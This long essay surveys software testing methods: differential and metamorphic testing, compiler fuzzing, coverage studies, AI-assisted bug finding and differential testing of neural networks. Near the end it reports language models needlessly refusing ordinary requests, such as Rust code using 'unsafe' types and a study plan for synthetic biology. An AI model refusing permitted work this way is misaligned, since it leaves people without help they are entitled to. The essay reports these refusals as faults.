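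Some pairs of versions failed together much more often than average. Version 8, from the University of Virginia, failed on 323 inputs, and version 20, from the University of California, failed on all of them. If the two had failed independently, the expected number of joint failures would have been less than one.

The students had made some of the same mistakes. Four compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which works in exact mathematics but can fail when a computer rounds the numbers. Some checked for only one of the two ways three points can lie on a line. Knight and Leveson estimate that about half of the faults involved two or more programs. They suggest that different people go wrong in the same places because some parts of a problem are harder than others.

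These figures somewhat exaggerate the danger for differential testing. Knight and Leveson counted how often programs failed on the same input, even if their wrong outputs differed, and a difference would still alert a tester. They also stress that their result comes from one small problem. Yang and colleagues looked for the same effect in compilers, but never saw two unrelated compilers produce the same wrong output for a Csmith program. They think this is because most of the bugs were in the stages that rearrange a program to make it faster, and each compiler does this on its own internal version of the program.

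The certificate libraries are more like the students' programs. Four of them accepted certificates that were not valid for identifying a server, so a tester who had only those four would have seen no disagreement. Programmers seem more likely to make the same omission than the same mistake in complicated internal code. When one programmer forgets a rule, others often forget it too, as with the empty order in `unit_price`.

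This matters more now that extra versions are easy to produce. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have begun using language models to generate many programs from one specification. Programs from the same model could easily share its misreadings of the specification.

### Checking a program against itself

Many programs have no other implementation to compare them with. Metamorphic testing needs only one program and a metamorphic relation, which is a known relation between the outputs for two related inputs. A tester can check whether the relation holds without knowing either correct output.

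Take a function that calculates sines. A tester may not know the sine of 40 degrees, but school trigonometry gives the relation sin(x) = sin(180° − x), so the sine of 140 degrees has to be the same. The table shows what happens with a correct function and two faulty ones:

| How the function calculates the sine | 40° | 140° | Relation holds? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly | 0.643 | 0.643 | yes |
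| x − x³/6 + x⁵/120, with x in radians | 0.643 | 0.738 | no |
| x(180 − x)/8100, with x in degrees | 0.691 | 0.691 | yes |

The second function uses the first three terms of an infinite series. It is accurate for small angles but inaccurate for large ones, so testing the relation reveals the error. The third function follows a parabola with roughly the shape of a sine curve. It calculates its result from the product of x and 180 − x, so it gives the same wrong answer for both angles. Because it satisfies the relation for every angle, no test of that relation will catch it.

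A different relation will catch the parabola's error. The squares of sin(x) and sin(90° − x) must add up to 1, but the parabola gives 0.691 for 40 degrees and 0.802 for 50 degrees, and their squares add up to 1.12. The two relations together still don't define a sine, because a function that returned 0.7071 for every angle would satisfy both.

*Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) introduced the method as a way to get more out of tests that a program has passed. Testers usually file such tests away, but Chen and colleagues assume the program still has a fault and use the answer it gave to design another test.

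One of their examples is a program that searches for a number in a sorted list by repeatedly halving the part left to search. They planted a fault that makes it skip one entry whenever it moves to the right half. When asked to find 25 in the list 4, 6, 10, 15, 18, 25, 40, the program correctly returns position 6. The neighbours of 25 must then be in positions 5 and 7, so the tester searches for 18 and 40. The program reports that neither is in the list.

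Another example is a program that finds the shortest route between two points on a map. On a large map, nobody can easily check that a route is the shortest. But if every road runs both ways, the shortest distance from A to B must equal the shortest distance from B to A. The distances from A to any stop on the route and from that stop to B must also add up to the total. Chen and colleagues planted a fault in this program too, and checking either relation exposed it.

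### Changing code that never runs

One of the most productive relations can test a compiler without a second one for comparison. In *Compiler Validation via Equivalence Modulo Inputs* (2014), Le, Afshari and Su run a program on an input and record which lines run. They then delete some of the lines that didn't run, compile the changed program and run it on the same input. Since the deleted lines didn't affect the first run, the output must stay the same.

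Suppose a programmer has repaired `unit_price` so that the default discount is 0. For a non-member who buys ten items for a total of 200, the function returns 20 without running line 4, which sets the discount for members and bulk buyers. A tester could change the discount on that line from 5 to 5,000, and the function should still return 20 for this customer. The original and changed programs are therefore equivalent "modulo" this input. More generally, programs P and Q are equivalent modulo a set of inputs I if P(i) = Q(i) for every i in I. If the compiled versions of P and Q give different results for one of those inputs, the compiler has a bug.

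Code that never runs can expose a compiler bug because the compiler doesn't know which input the program will get. It has to translate every line correctly, and its decisions about one line depend on the lines around it. Le and colleagues took a program from GCC's test suite with ten checks, each of which would stop the program if a value was wrong. All the values were right, so none of the stop commands ran. Their tool, Orion, deleted five of those commands. This made the function that contained them short enough for LLVM's C compiler to copy it into the place that called it, a common way to speed up a program. There, two other speed-ups clashed and the compiled program went wrong, a bug that the developer who fixed it called "very, very concerning".

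In 11 months, the method led to 147 confirmed bugs in GCC and LLVM, and developers had already fixed more than 100 of them. Most were silent mistranslations, whereas most of Csmith's had been crashes. The two tools complement each other, since Le and colleagues applied Orion mainly to programs that Csmith had generated. Like Csmith, Orion found no bugs in the proved parts of CompCert. A later tool, Hermes, also changes code that runs, while keeping the program's behaviour the same. *Finding Compiler Bugs via Live Code Mutation* (Sun, 2016) reports that Hermes found another 168 confirmed bugs in 13 months.

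### Properties, and an agent that proposes them

A tester can also state a rule about single outputs. The rule "a price is never negative" would expose the fault in `unit_price` as soon as a test had a member buy something cheap. In property-based testing, the programmer states a property that should hold for every input of some kind, and a tool generates inputs in search of a counterexample. Metamorphic relations are one kind of property. Another common kind is the round trip. For example, saving a document and opening it again should leave it unchanged.

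Properties, like relations, can be too weak. *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, by Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues, gives the example of a test for a sorting function that checks that no item in the output is larger than the next. A function that always returned an empty list would pass, so the test also needs to check that the output contains the same items as the input.

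Programmers use property-based testing less than ordinary tests because good properties are hard to think of. In October 2025, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues, in *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, gave that job to an AI agent, a language model (Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1) that can read files and run commands by itself. The agent read a piece of code and its documentation, proposed properties that the code seemed meant to have, then wrote and ran the tests. When a test failed, the agent had to decide whether the code or the test was at fault. It also had to question tests that passed. In one run, it noticed that its own test hid any errors that occurred in it, rewrote the test and found a bug.

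The agent worked through 933 modules from 100 popular Python packages and wrote 984 bug reports. Two of the researchers checked 50 of them and judged 56 per cent to be valid bugs, but only 32 per cent to be both valid and worth reporting to the developers. Because the sample was small, the share of valid reports could plausibly be between 42 and 70 per cent. The sample came from the reports that the model had scored in the top 80 per cent, so the share among all 984 may be lower. The two researchers also disagreed fairly often before they settled on a verdict. The model's scores did help identify valid reports, since 18 of the 21 with top marks were valid.

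Maaz and colleagues sent five reports to developers. One concerned NumPy, the main Python library for numerical work. Its function for drawing random numbers from the Wald distribution sometimes returned negative numbers, though the distribution contains only positive ones. A rounding problem caused the error. The agent's fix was wrong, so the researchers wrote a better one. In a package for Amazon's cloud service, a function meant to split a table into chunks returned the first chunk repeatedly. The agent caught this by checking whether the chunks added up to the original table.

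Another of the five turned out not to be a bug. The agent had assumed that the `easter()` function should always return a Sunday, and found years for which it didn't. The maintainers replied that this was intended, because the function can use the older Julian calendar, and the date it then returns may not fall on a Sunday in the modern calendar.

### What people have to supply

The computing cost only about $10 for each valid bug, but checking the reports was not cheap. In a second round, Maaz and colleagues paid three experts to review the most serious reports, which took an average of an hour per bug, and discarded any report that at least one expert was unsure about.

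Differential testing needs at least two systems that do the same job. C has many compilers because it is popular and has a written standard, but most programs were written once, for one customer, and customers won't pay for a second implementation just to test the first. Even when there are several systems to compare, the tester has to know which differences the specification allows. For example, Csmith's programs can't usefully compare a compiler that uses 16-bit integers with one that uses 32-bit integers, because both may be right even when their outputs differ.

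Metamorphic and property-based testing need true relations, which come from knowing the program's subject. Someone has to know that roads run both ways, for example, or which calendar a date is in. A false relation produces false alarms, while a weak one lets wrong answers through, and the test results alone may not show which kind the tester has. But knowing a relation is much easier than writing a full specification. Anyone can tell that a mirror image of a cyclist still shows a cyclist, and a tester can also compare the outputs of several models trained to recognise cyclists.

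## What do fuzzers miss, and what does AI code review find instead?

A better oracle helps only if a test triggers the failure. Developers often use code coverage to judge how well a fuzzer searches for bugs, and several groups have measured how closely coverage correlates with finding them.

In *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014) assembled thousands of test suites of different sizes for five large Java programs. They planted small faults in the programs and counted how many each suite caught. Suites with more coverage caught more faults, but they also tended to contain more tests. Among suites of the same size, the correlation between coverage and faults caught was only low to moderate.

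*On the Reliability of Coverage-Based Fuzzer Benchmarking* (Böhme, Szekeres and Metzman, 2022) reports a very strong correlation between the amount of code a fuzzer covered and the number of bugs it found. But when the researchers ranked several fuzzers by coverage and then by bugs, the two rankings did not agree well. Both results can hold. Suppose fuzzer A covers 60 per cent of a program in a day and finds five bugs, while fuzzer B covers 58 per cent and finds seven. Each fuzzer finds more bugs as it covers more code, even though the one with less coverage finds more bugs overall.

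Shirai, Nourry and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing*, analysed about 1.12 million real-world OSS-Fuzz sessions from 878 projects. Coverage kept rising over successive sessions, but the fuzzers found bugs at the highest rate early on, because many bugs were already in the code when a project joined. Later bugs were more likely to turn up when coverage had changed, whether it had risen or fallen. A fall probably means that developers had just added code that the fuzzer had only partly explored. An earlier study that Shirai and colleagues cite traced 77 per cent of fuzzing bugs to recent changes in the code.

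Coverage is thus only a rough guide to how many bugs a fuzzer will find.

### Code that nobody fuzzed

OSS-Fuzz now covers more than 1,300 projects, and some developers treat enrolment as a formality. GitHub's *Bugs that survive the heat of continuous fuzzing* describes three projects in which security researchers found serious flaws that years of fuzzing had missed.

GStreamer plays audio and video on many Linux desktops, and Ubuntu also uses it to make thumbnails when a user opens a folder. A researcher at GitHub Security Lab found 29 new vulnerabilities in GStreamer after it had been fuzzed continuously for seven years. OSS-Fuzz was running only two fuzzers on it, and they covered about 19 per cent of its code. OpenSSL, which developers have watched closely since Heartbleed, had 139 fuzzers.

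The second project, Poppler, had better numbers, with 16 fuzzers covering about 60 per cent of its code. Poppler reads PDF files for Evince, long Ubuntu's standard document viewer. But Evince also comes with DjVuLibre, a library for a format used for scanned documents around 2000. OSS-Fuzz's build did not include DjVuLibre, so the coverage figure did not reflect it. DjVuLibre contained a flaw that let an attacker take over a computer if the user opened a malicious file.

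Exiv2 is a library that reads and writes photo metadata, such as the date and camera model. Researchers who fuzz such libraries usually focus on decoding, where a program reads an untrusted file, and neglect encoding, where it writes a file. GitHub blames this neglect for the new vulnerabilities that kept appearing in Exiv2 more than three years after it joined OSS-Fuzz. Encoding is riskier than it looks because many online services automatically convert or resize uploaded pictures.

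A fuzzer's mutations don't depend on anyone's idea of a likely input, but a person still decides which functions the harness calls. In these projects, bugs survived in code that people had considered unimportant or had not considered at all. GitHub also notes that some projects enrolled in OSS-Fuzz fail to compile there and so aren't fuzzed, though their developers may still believe they are.

### One fatal value

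A bug can also survive in code that the fuzzer runs all the time. GitHub's example is a small web server with a calculation like this:

```
size = content_length / (2 * 2156 - padding)
```

The visitor's request sets the padding. If the padding is exactly 4,312, the server divides by zero and crashes. The fuzzer ran this function 1,910 times without finding the bug, although the faulty line counted as covered after the first run. If the padding were a random 32-bit number each time, the chance of hitting 4,312 in 1,910 runs would be about one in 2.2 million.

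This is the same difficulty as with the four-byte check for "FUZZ". A padding of 4,311 takes the same edges as a padding of 7, so the fuzzer doesn't keep it. GitHub's remedy is "value coverage", which divides a variable's possible values into ranges and treats each range as a separate branch. The fuzzer then keeps an input from every range it reaches. If the ranges are narrow enough, one of those inputs will have a padding close to 4,312, and mutations that add or subtract small numbers can then reach 4,312 exactly.

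But a fuzzer that did this for every variable would accumulate too many near-identical inputs, so the tester has to choose a few variables that the input controls directly and that feed into risky operations. A tester who can see that the padding meets these criteria is already close to finding the bug by reading the code.

Fuzzers that ignore the order of jumps, as AFL does, can also miss bugs. If a program passes data through a chain of plugins, running A before B may leave the program in a different state from running B before A. Some fuzzers can record the last few blocks along with each edge, but this gives them much more to cover. The GitHub researcher aims for more than 90 per cent edge coverage but considers 60 per cent very good when the preceding blocks are also counted.

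Other bugs need more data or time than a fuzzer allows. AFL limits inputs to about a megabyte, but a flaw in the libxml2 library appears only with inputs above two gigabytes. One Poppler flaw requires an attacker to increase a counter about 4.3 billion times. Demonstrating it took 12 hours, while fuzzers typically stop a run after a small fraction of a second.

An extreme case is a flaw in libwebp, Google's library for WebP images, which Chrome and Safari both use. Attackers were exploiting it before Google's fuzzers found it. SRLabs' *Advanced fuzzing unmasks elusive vulnerabilities* describes an attempt by the lead developer of AFL++ to find out why the fuzzers had missed it. Two of the project's seven harnesses crashed when he gave them a file known to trigger the flaw, so the harnesses were not the problem. He then ran many differently configured fuzzers for three days and had them record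 coverage only in functions on the way to the bug, but none of them found it.

The flaw appeared only if the image contained a set of tables whose total size slightly exceeded the memory set aside for them. Smaller tables did no harm, and libwebp rejected larger ones. To build the right tables, a fuzzer had to guess about 20 bytes exactly, out of about 10^48 possible combinations, with no new coverage along the way to show that it was getting closer.

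An early version of the SRLabs article reported that the fuzzers had succeeded, but a partly corrupted file had accidentally been included among the seeds. The fuzzers do reach the crash after about 40 hours if they start from a seed that already has two thirds of the required tables. Whether a fuzzer can find a bug can therefore depend on its seeds, which people usually pick from ordinary, valid files.

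### When nothing crashes

The oracle also reintroduces the tester's assumptions. *Finding Bugs* (matklad, 2026) discusses a bug in Rust's library for regular expressions, which are patterns for searching text. The pattern `.abb|b` means "any character followed by abb, or else just b". In the text "zabb", it should match all four letters, but an older version of the library returned only "b". Another programmer had run a generic fuzzer on the library without an oracle to tell right matches from wrong ones, and it had missed the bug.

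matklad wrote a small fuzzer that checked the matches and found the bug, after first finding a different one. This is weak evidence, as matklad says, since the target was known in advance. But the second bug was a genuine surprise. matklad's advice is to treat any bug that gets past a fuzzer as a bug in the fuzzer, and to repair that before repairing the program.

The wrong match is a logic bug, a fault that makes a program break its own rules without crashing. The crash rule doesn't catch such bugs, and coverage may not guide a fuzzer towards them. Park and Yun (2026) write in *Agentic Fuzzing* that triggering a logic bug in mature software often takes several steps of reasoning that leave no distinctive trace in how the program runs. To find one, a tester needs to know what the code is meant to do. Programmers often don't write this down, but a reader can sometimes work it out from names,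 comments and the surrounding code.

Language models can now do this kind of reading. They can also write and run a test for each suspected bug, which lets them discard wrong guesses.

### A fuzzer and a language model on the same browser

Groß (2026), in *Fuzzers vs. AI*, compared fuzzing with AI code review for Project Zero, Google's team of security researchers. The comparison used V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Google checks new V8 code for bugs with two automatic systems. Fuzzilli, a fuzzer built for JavaScript engines, usually starts on a change within a few hours. BigSleep, a language-model system, reviews new changes once a day and writes a test case for any bug it finds.

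Groß took the reports that each system filed between April and September 2026. The winner depends on what one counts:

| What Groß counted | Fuzzilli | BigSleep |
|---|---|---|
| All bug reports | 316 | 441 |
| Reports classed as vulnerabilities | 178 | 95 |
| Vulnerabilities that led to a fix, without known duplicates | 37 | 45 |

BigSleep's lead in the first row came partly from counting configuration problems, which were real but had little effect on security. Duplicates inflated Fuzzilli's lead in the second row. The reporting system tells crashes apart by where in the code they happen, so it may file two reports for one bug that crashes the program in two slightly different places. The last row is the fairest comparison, and Groß calls it roughly a tie.

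The two systems reported largely different bugs, with an overlap of only 25 per cent. Groß warns that comparing reports tends to underestimate the overlap, probably in part because developers may fix a bug that one system reports before the other can find it. In dedicated experiments on vulnerabilities reported since 2023, the overlap was about 60 per cent. Either way, a team that ran only one system would miss a substantial share of the bugs, and Groß recommends running both.

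Fuzzilli was a strong baseline for BigSleep, because it is a specialised tool and V8 is among the most heavily fuzzed programs. But Groß could not compare the costs, because nobody had tuned either system to find the most bugs for the money. The tie would mean something different if one system cost ten times as much as the other.

### Twenty-one known logic bugs

Crashes are a fuzzer's home ground. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) describes a test away from it, which compared four ways of using a language model to find logic bugs:

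- **Agentic code review:** the model reads the code, forms guesses about what might be wrong and tests them.
- **Informal correctness proofs:** the model tries to argue step by step that the code obeys its rules, and looks for a bug where the argument fails.
- **Assisted fuzzing:** the model helps to set up and direct a fuzzer.
- **Symbolic execution:** a tool runs the program with unknowns in place of the input, as in algebra, and solves for values that would produce a given result.

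*Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that researchers chose 21 bugs disclosed between 2016 and 2026: nine in the database program SQLite, eight in an image library and four in two compression libraries. They gave Claude Mythos 5 the source code from before each repair. The model had three runs per bug and could submit up to 1,000 inputs per run. It succeeded if any input made the repaired and unrepaired versions give different results.

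This grading is differential testing, with the repaired program as the second system. It gave the researchers a reliable oracle, but only because somebody had already found and fixed each bug. The model itself had no such oracle while it searched. In one set of trials it had to infer from the code which rule the program was breaking, and in the other the researchers told it the rule:

| Method | Bugs found from code alone | Bugs found with the rule supplied |
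|---|---|---|
| Agentic code review | 11 | 20 |
| Informal correctness proofs | 8 | 21 |
| Assisted fuzzing | 0 | 1 |
| Symbolic execution | 0 | 2 |

The last figure needs a qualification because, in the symbolic execution trial with the rule supplied, the model found 13 bugs just by reading the code, and the tool confirmed only two of them.

The zeros in the first column are expected, because the benchmark contains only logic bugs, which tools that detect crashes tend to miss. The fuzzer would have done better on a benchmark of memory errors. In the second column, knowing the rule nearly doubled the score for code review and more than doubled it for proofs, so for a model that reads code, much of the difficulty lay in working out what the program should do. Assisted fuzzing found just one more bug, probably because the fuzzer still had trouble reaching the rare inputs that broke the rule.

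With only 21 bugs, the difference between 11 and 8 could be due to chance, and 17 of the bugs came from two projects. The bugs were also public, so some may have been in the models' training data. The researchers tried to gauge this by asking the models about each bug without showing them the code. Stronger evidence against recall comes from a separate search, in which the researchers found previously undisclosed bugs in macOS, the Rust compiler, the security-chip project Caliptra and a part of Linux that checks small programs before running them.

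The results also depend heavily on the model. With agentic review and no rule supplied, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one of the 21 bugs and Claude Opus 4.5 found five. Both date from late 2025. Claude Mythos 5.2, from November 2026, found 15.

### Old flaws in well-tested code

In November 2026, Anthropic disclosed a flaw that fuzzers and human readers had missed for 18 years. It was in EDK II, the open-source project behind most server firmware, the software that starts a machine before its operating system loads. Anthropic's *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (2026) reports that an internal research model found the flaw.

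The faulty code runs when a server starts up over a network instead of from its own disk. Other machines may then send the server error messages, which the firmware copies into a buffer of fixed size. Because the code miscalculated the length, an oversized message could overwrite the memory beyond the buffer. At the least, this stops the server from starting, and an attacker who knows the exact firmware could run code before the operating system and its defences have loaded.

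*Anthropic's AI Found an 18-Year-Old Critical Flaw Hiding in Server Firmware* (Faisal, 2026) dates the mistake to April 2008. Maintainers had since revised the code four times, security auditors had reviewed it, and fuzzing projects had targeted it. Google's review system flagged the same flaw in May, and Anthropic's model found it independently in September, from the source code alone (ThreatRoundup, *Google and Anthropic AI Both Found the 18-Year-Old UEFI Boot Bug*, 2026).

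Fuzzers may have missed this bug because no harness delivered the right kind of error message at the right moment, though the published accounts don't settle this. That seems more likely than the lack of a suitable oracle, since AddressSanitizer detects writes past the end of a buffer.

*Myths in R2Land* (pancake, 2026) describes a similar case on a larger scale in radare2, a reverse-engineering tool. Its maintainer, pancake, had used fuzzing, AddressSanitizer and other automatic checks on it for years, and had fixed every bug that an OpenAI tool reported early in 2026. In October, Anthropic's scanner sent 372 more reports. pancake tested every one and saw no false alarms. Many came with AddressSanitizer crash logs, so the model was often relying on the same oracle as a fuzzer, but it was better at working out which inputs to try.

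That record is far cleaner than the one Maaz and colleagues reported for their Python agent a year earlier. Anthropic's public ledger of AI-found flaws is closer to pancake's experience. External security firms confirmed 6,009 of the 6,376 findings they reviewed (94.2 per cent). But the ledger lists 37,966 candidates, so the firms had reviewed only about one in six, and they may well have started with the most promising. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* adds that Anthropic is holding back some confirmed vulnerabilities because it and its partners lack the people to process them. Finding a vulnerability worth acting on still costs a few thousand dollars.

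### Proofs, and a fuzzer aimed at a rule

Language models are also reviving formal proof, Dijkstra's preferred method. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude formally proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, and along the way found bugs that had gone undetected for years. Such proofs used to take experts years, so hardly any ordinary software had them.

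Fuzzing can find bugs in code that a proof doesn't cover. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes fuzzing a version of the compression library zlib that had a computer-checked proof, written in the language Lean. The fuzzer exposed a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program needs to run. Csmith had likewise found CompCert's bugs just outside the part that the proof covered.

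The two approaches can also be combined. In a system called Code-Augur, a language model reads a program and adds checks to the code for the rules the program seems meant to obey. A fuzzer then searches for inputs that break these rules. Coming close to breaking a rule counts as progress, much as reaching a new edge does in AFL. *The Jagged Neurosymbolic Frontier*, a post from Imperial College London, reports that on two benchmarks this system found between 34 and 370 per cent more bugs than leading systems based on AI agents. That is a much better result for fuzzing than the single logic bug in Anthropic's trial. Counting partial progress may explain the difference, but the two tests used different bugs and can't be compared directly.

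### Do fuzzers still beat readers?

The results from 2026 suggest that human reviewers miss bugs both because they share the programmer's assumptions and because they lack time. The early successes of fuzzing had pointed to the first reason and suggested that a search with no assumptions does better. Reviewers missed the EDK II flaw even though it was visible in the source code. The flaws they missed most often required them to follow a piece of memory or a permission through a large program. A language model can do that for every function in a project and then test whether the suspected flaws are real.

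Even a fuzzer's search depends on human assumptions, since people choose the harness, the seeds and the oracle. But fuzzers are still useful. Fuzzilli kept finding vulnerabilities in V8 that BigSleep missed, and a model that infers the wrong rule from the code can overlook a bug just as a person would.

Reviewers can find bugs by reading code partly because programmers write it for other people as well as for machines. A neural network's weights aren't written to be read, so testers have to rely much more on running the network and comparing its outputs.

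## What does comparing neural networks with one another reveal?

*DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) was the first large attempt to bring differential testing to neural networks. Its tool takes several networks trained for the same task and an input on which they all agree, then alters the input until one network disagrees with the rest. Nobody has to label the altered input, because if two networks classify a picture as a car and a third classifies it as a face, at least one of them is wrong.

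### Searching for a disagreement

DeepXplore finds its way with the gradient, a calculation that gives, for every pixel, how much a chosen quantity would rise if that pixel became slightly brighter. Training uses the same mathematics to adjust a network's weights while the input stays fixed. DeepXplore keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the input, a method called gradient ascent. The quantity it tries to increase is

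J(x) = Σ Fₖ(x)[c] − λ₁Fⱼ(x)[c] + λ₂fₙ(x)

where x is the input and c is the class that every network gave the seed, such as "car". Fₖ(x)[c] is the probability that network k assigns to that class. DeepXplore picks one network at random, network j, to be the dissenter, and the sum Σ runs over all the others. The sum is therefore large when the other networks still answer "car", and subtracting the next term favours inputs that network j no longer classifies as a car. The number λ₁ sets how hard the search pushes on network j. In the last term, fₙ(x) is the activation of a neuron that no test has yet activated, which draws the search towards unused parts of the networks, and λ₂ sets how much that counts.

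Suppose three networks assign probabilities of 0.90, 0.80 and 0.85 that a photograph shows a car. If the third is the dissenter, λ₁ is 1 and λ₂ is 0, then J is 0.90 + 0.80 − 0.85 = 0.85. A slightly darker photograph might score 0.88, 0.79 and 0.70, which raises J to 0.97. All three networks still answer "car", but the increase in J signals progress toward a disagreement. AFL had no such signal for the four-byte "FUZZ" check, because every wrong guess took the same edges.

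Unconstrained gradient ascent would change each pixel separately and could produce pictures that no camera would take. Pei and colleagues therefore allowed only three kinds of change to images. The first makes every pixel brighter or darker by the same amount, to imitate a change in the light. The second alters only one small rectangle, as if something were blocking part of the lens, and the third adds several tiny dark patches, to imitate dirt. For Android apps, the search could only add entries to the manifest, the file in which an app lists its components and the permissions it requests, so that the app would still work.

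They tested three networks on each of five tasks, starting from 2,000 seeds for each network:

| Task | Disagreements found per network |
|---|---|
| Reading handwritten digits (MNIST) | 827 to 1,968 |
| Recognising objects in photographs (ImageNet) | 1,969 to 1,996 |
| Steering a car from camera images (Udacity) | 1,720 to 1,930 |
| Spotting malicious PDF files (Contagio/VirusTotal) | 789 to 1,253 |
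| Spotting malicious Android apps (Drebin) | 2,000 |

In the best-known example, a driving network correctly steered left on a bend. When DeepXplore darkened the picture slightly, the network steered right, into the guardrail. This is clearly a failure, since the correct direction does not depend on how bright the picture is.

The networks were small and are long out of date, so the counts are a poor guide to how often a current model fails. Nobody checked the counted disagreements one by one, either. Pei and colleagues warn that tiny changes to one picture that causes a disagreement can produce any number of others that do so for the same reason, so a high count does not mean many different weaknesses. But the experiment did show that networks with good test scores could disagree after a simple change to almost any photograph.

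### Comparing versions of one model

Many developers already have an earlier version or a compressed copy of their model to compare it with. Compression stores each weight with fewer digits so that the model needs less memory and computation. An average score can hide changes in individual answers. If the original and the compressed copy each answer 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, compression may have changed nothing, or it may have made 40 right answers wrong and corrected 40 others. Comparing the answers question by question shows which happened.

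Disagreements are harder to find when the networks are very similar. Pei and colleagues trained variants of a small digit-recognition network and counted how many steps DeepXplore took to find an input that each variant classified differently from the original. It took 257 steps on average when the training sets differed by 10,000 of the 60,000 images, and 616 when they differed by 100. When they differed by a single image, DeepXplore had found no such input after 1,000 steps.

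Comparing networks can also help locate the fault behind a failure, which is rarely possible with a neural network. Pei and colleagues trained two copies of a digit-reading network, one on correct labels and one on a set in which 30 per cent of the nines were labelled as ones. They used DeepXplore to generate pictures that the clean copy read as a nine and the corrupted copy as a one, then searched the training data for the most similar pictures. This identified 95.6 per cent of the mislabelled images. The method worked because the copies differed only in their training labels and the researchers already had a clean copy.

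Models from the same family also differ in other ways. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, gave language models a very large set of artificial requests. After removing near-duplicates, they had 9,245 requests on which Claude 4 Opus and Claude 4 Sonnet gave substantially different answers, and 10,160 on which GPT-4.1 and its smaller version, GPT-4.1 mini, did. Some of the differences exposed needless refusals. One request was for a code snippet that used "unsafe" types, an ordinary feature of the programming language Rust. Several larger models refused it, while smaller ones treated it as harmless.

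Opus also refused a request for a plan for studying synthetic biology. Zhang and colleagues trace this refusal to a separate filter that Anthropic had placed around Opus to block dangerous biological information. The comparison therefore found a fault in the product rather than in the model's weights.

### Faults in the code around a model

Differential testing applies almost unchanged to the ordinary software that surrounds every model. Most developers build networks with a library, usually PyTorch or TensorFlow. Each library can run a network directly, one operation after another, or compile it first into a faster form. Both methods should give the same results.

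A different Yang from the one behind Csmith led a project that tests this. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *May the Feedback Be with You!*, had a language model write small networks, ran each one both ways and compared the outputs. Computers round numbers, and compiled code may round them in a different order, so the outputs will rarely match exactly. The test therefore accepts two numbers a and b as equal if

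|a − b| ≤ 0.001 + 0.001 × |b|

This found 104 suspected bugs, and developers confirmed 93. One test padded a block of numbers, flattened it, cut it in half and subtracted one half from the other. Run directly, it gave −1.7754 at one position, but the compiled version gave −2.3608. PyTorch's compiler had merged the steps to save time and wrongly assumed that a value was always positive, when it could be zero. Developers rejected five reports because the differences were too small to matter, and the researchers then raised the tolerance for differences between outputs.

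Other testers compare processors. *Centaur*, a tool described in *Testing Deep Learning Libraries via Neurosymbolic Constraint Learning* (2026), runs the same operation on an ordinary processor and on a graphics chip. It also checks for crashes, and has led to 26 bug reports, 18 of which developers have confirmed. In one case, TensorFlow accepted a negative setting on the ordinary processor but stopped with an error on the graphics chip. The error came from Nvidia's code for the chip, which PyTorch also uses. PyTorch ran without trouble on both processors, so the testers concluded that the fault was in TensorFlow.

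Large language models also need serving software, which uses shortcuts to handle many users' requests at once efficiently. When a shortcut goes wrong, the model usually keeps producing fluent text. *Ekka* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a fault in vLLM, a popular serving program, that cut the score of Google's Gemma 3 model on one benchmark by nearly 30 per cent without an error message. When asked to total a sandwich order, the model gave $29 under a slower reference program and $100 under vLLM. Developers misdiagnosed the problem for months before they found that vLLM was misusing a setting that limits how much of the preceding text the model uses.

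Ekka, their tool, automates the comparison that eventually finds such bugs. It matches the parts of the two programs, runs both on the same input and compares the numbers that come out of each part. To separate bugs from rounding, it calculates a ratio:

R = ‖target − exact‖ / ‖reference − exact‖

The target is the suspect program's output and the reference is the trusted program's output, both at the low precision used in practice. "Exact" is the trusted program's output at full precision, and the bars denote the overall distance between two sets of numbers. If R is close to 1, the suspect program's error is no larger than rounding would cause. The bug is probably in the first part where R rises and stays high. On a benchmark of real bugs, Ekka identified the cause at the first attempt in 80 per cent of cases, and it also diagnosed four new errors that developers confirmed.

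Rounding can cause errors even when the code is correct. Gu and colleagues attribute about 19 per cent of the silent errors they studied to limited numerical precision alone. *A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines* (2025) reports that in 17 of 102 bugs that produced unexpected text, the output changed with the hardware or the shortcuts in use, although the users had switched off all randomness.

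### A missing likeliest word

In 2025, Anthropic's serving software had a fault that shows how little of this a user can see. At each step, a language model gives a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary, and the serving software picks one at random according to those probabilities. To avoid absurd choices, the software often keeps only the k most probable tokens, an operation called top-k. Finding exactly the top k among many thousands of tokens takes time, so Anthropic's software used a faster approximation, which could sometimes drop the most probable token.

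Suppose a model is asked for the capital of France and gives "Paris" a probability of 0.95 and "Lyon" 0.02. If top-k drops "Paris", the software has to choose from the remaining options, and the user may read that the capital is Lyon. The error looks like a gap in the model's knowledge, although the model's calculation was right.

A tester can expose the fault by running the approximate and exact operations on the same probabilities. The two lists of tokens may differ, because an approximate operation may miss a few near the bottom, but the likeliest token should be in both, and a program can check that. The tester must still find probabilities that trigger the fault. Theorem Labs' *Systematically generating tests that would have caught Anthropic's top‑K bug* describes generating tests from a general description of top-k, without using the input known to cause the failure. The method combines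 reasoning about the program's structure with property-based testing. The company reports that the computing needed grows with the logarithm of a bug's rarity. For a bug that affects one input in a million, random testing needs about a million tries on average, while the logarithm of a million (to base 2) is about 20. The demonstration was retrospective, since its designers knew which operation had failed.

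### Finding gaps in written rules

In all these comparisons of code, there is one right answer, apart from rounding differences, but language models often face requests with no single right answer. Zhang and colleagues used such requests to look for gaps in model specifications, the documents in which AI companies set out how their models should behave. They reasoned that unclear rules would give models mixed signals during training, and that different models would then settle the unclear cases differently.

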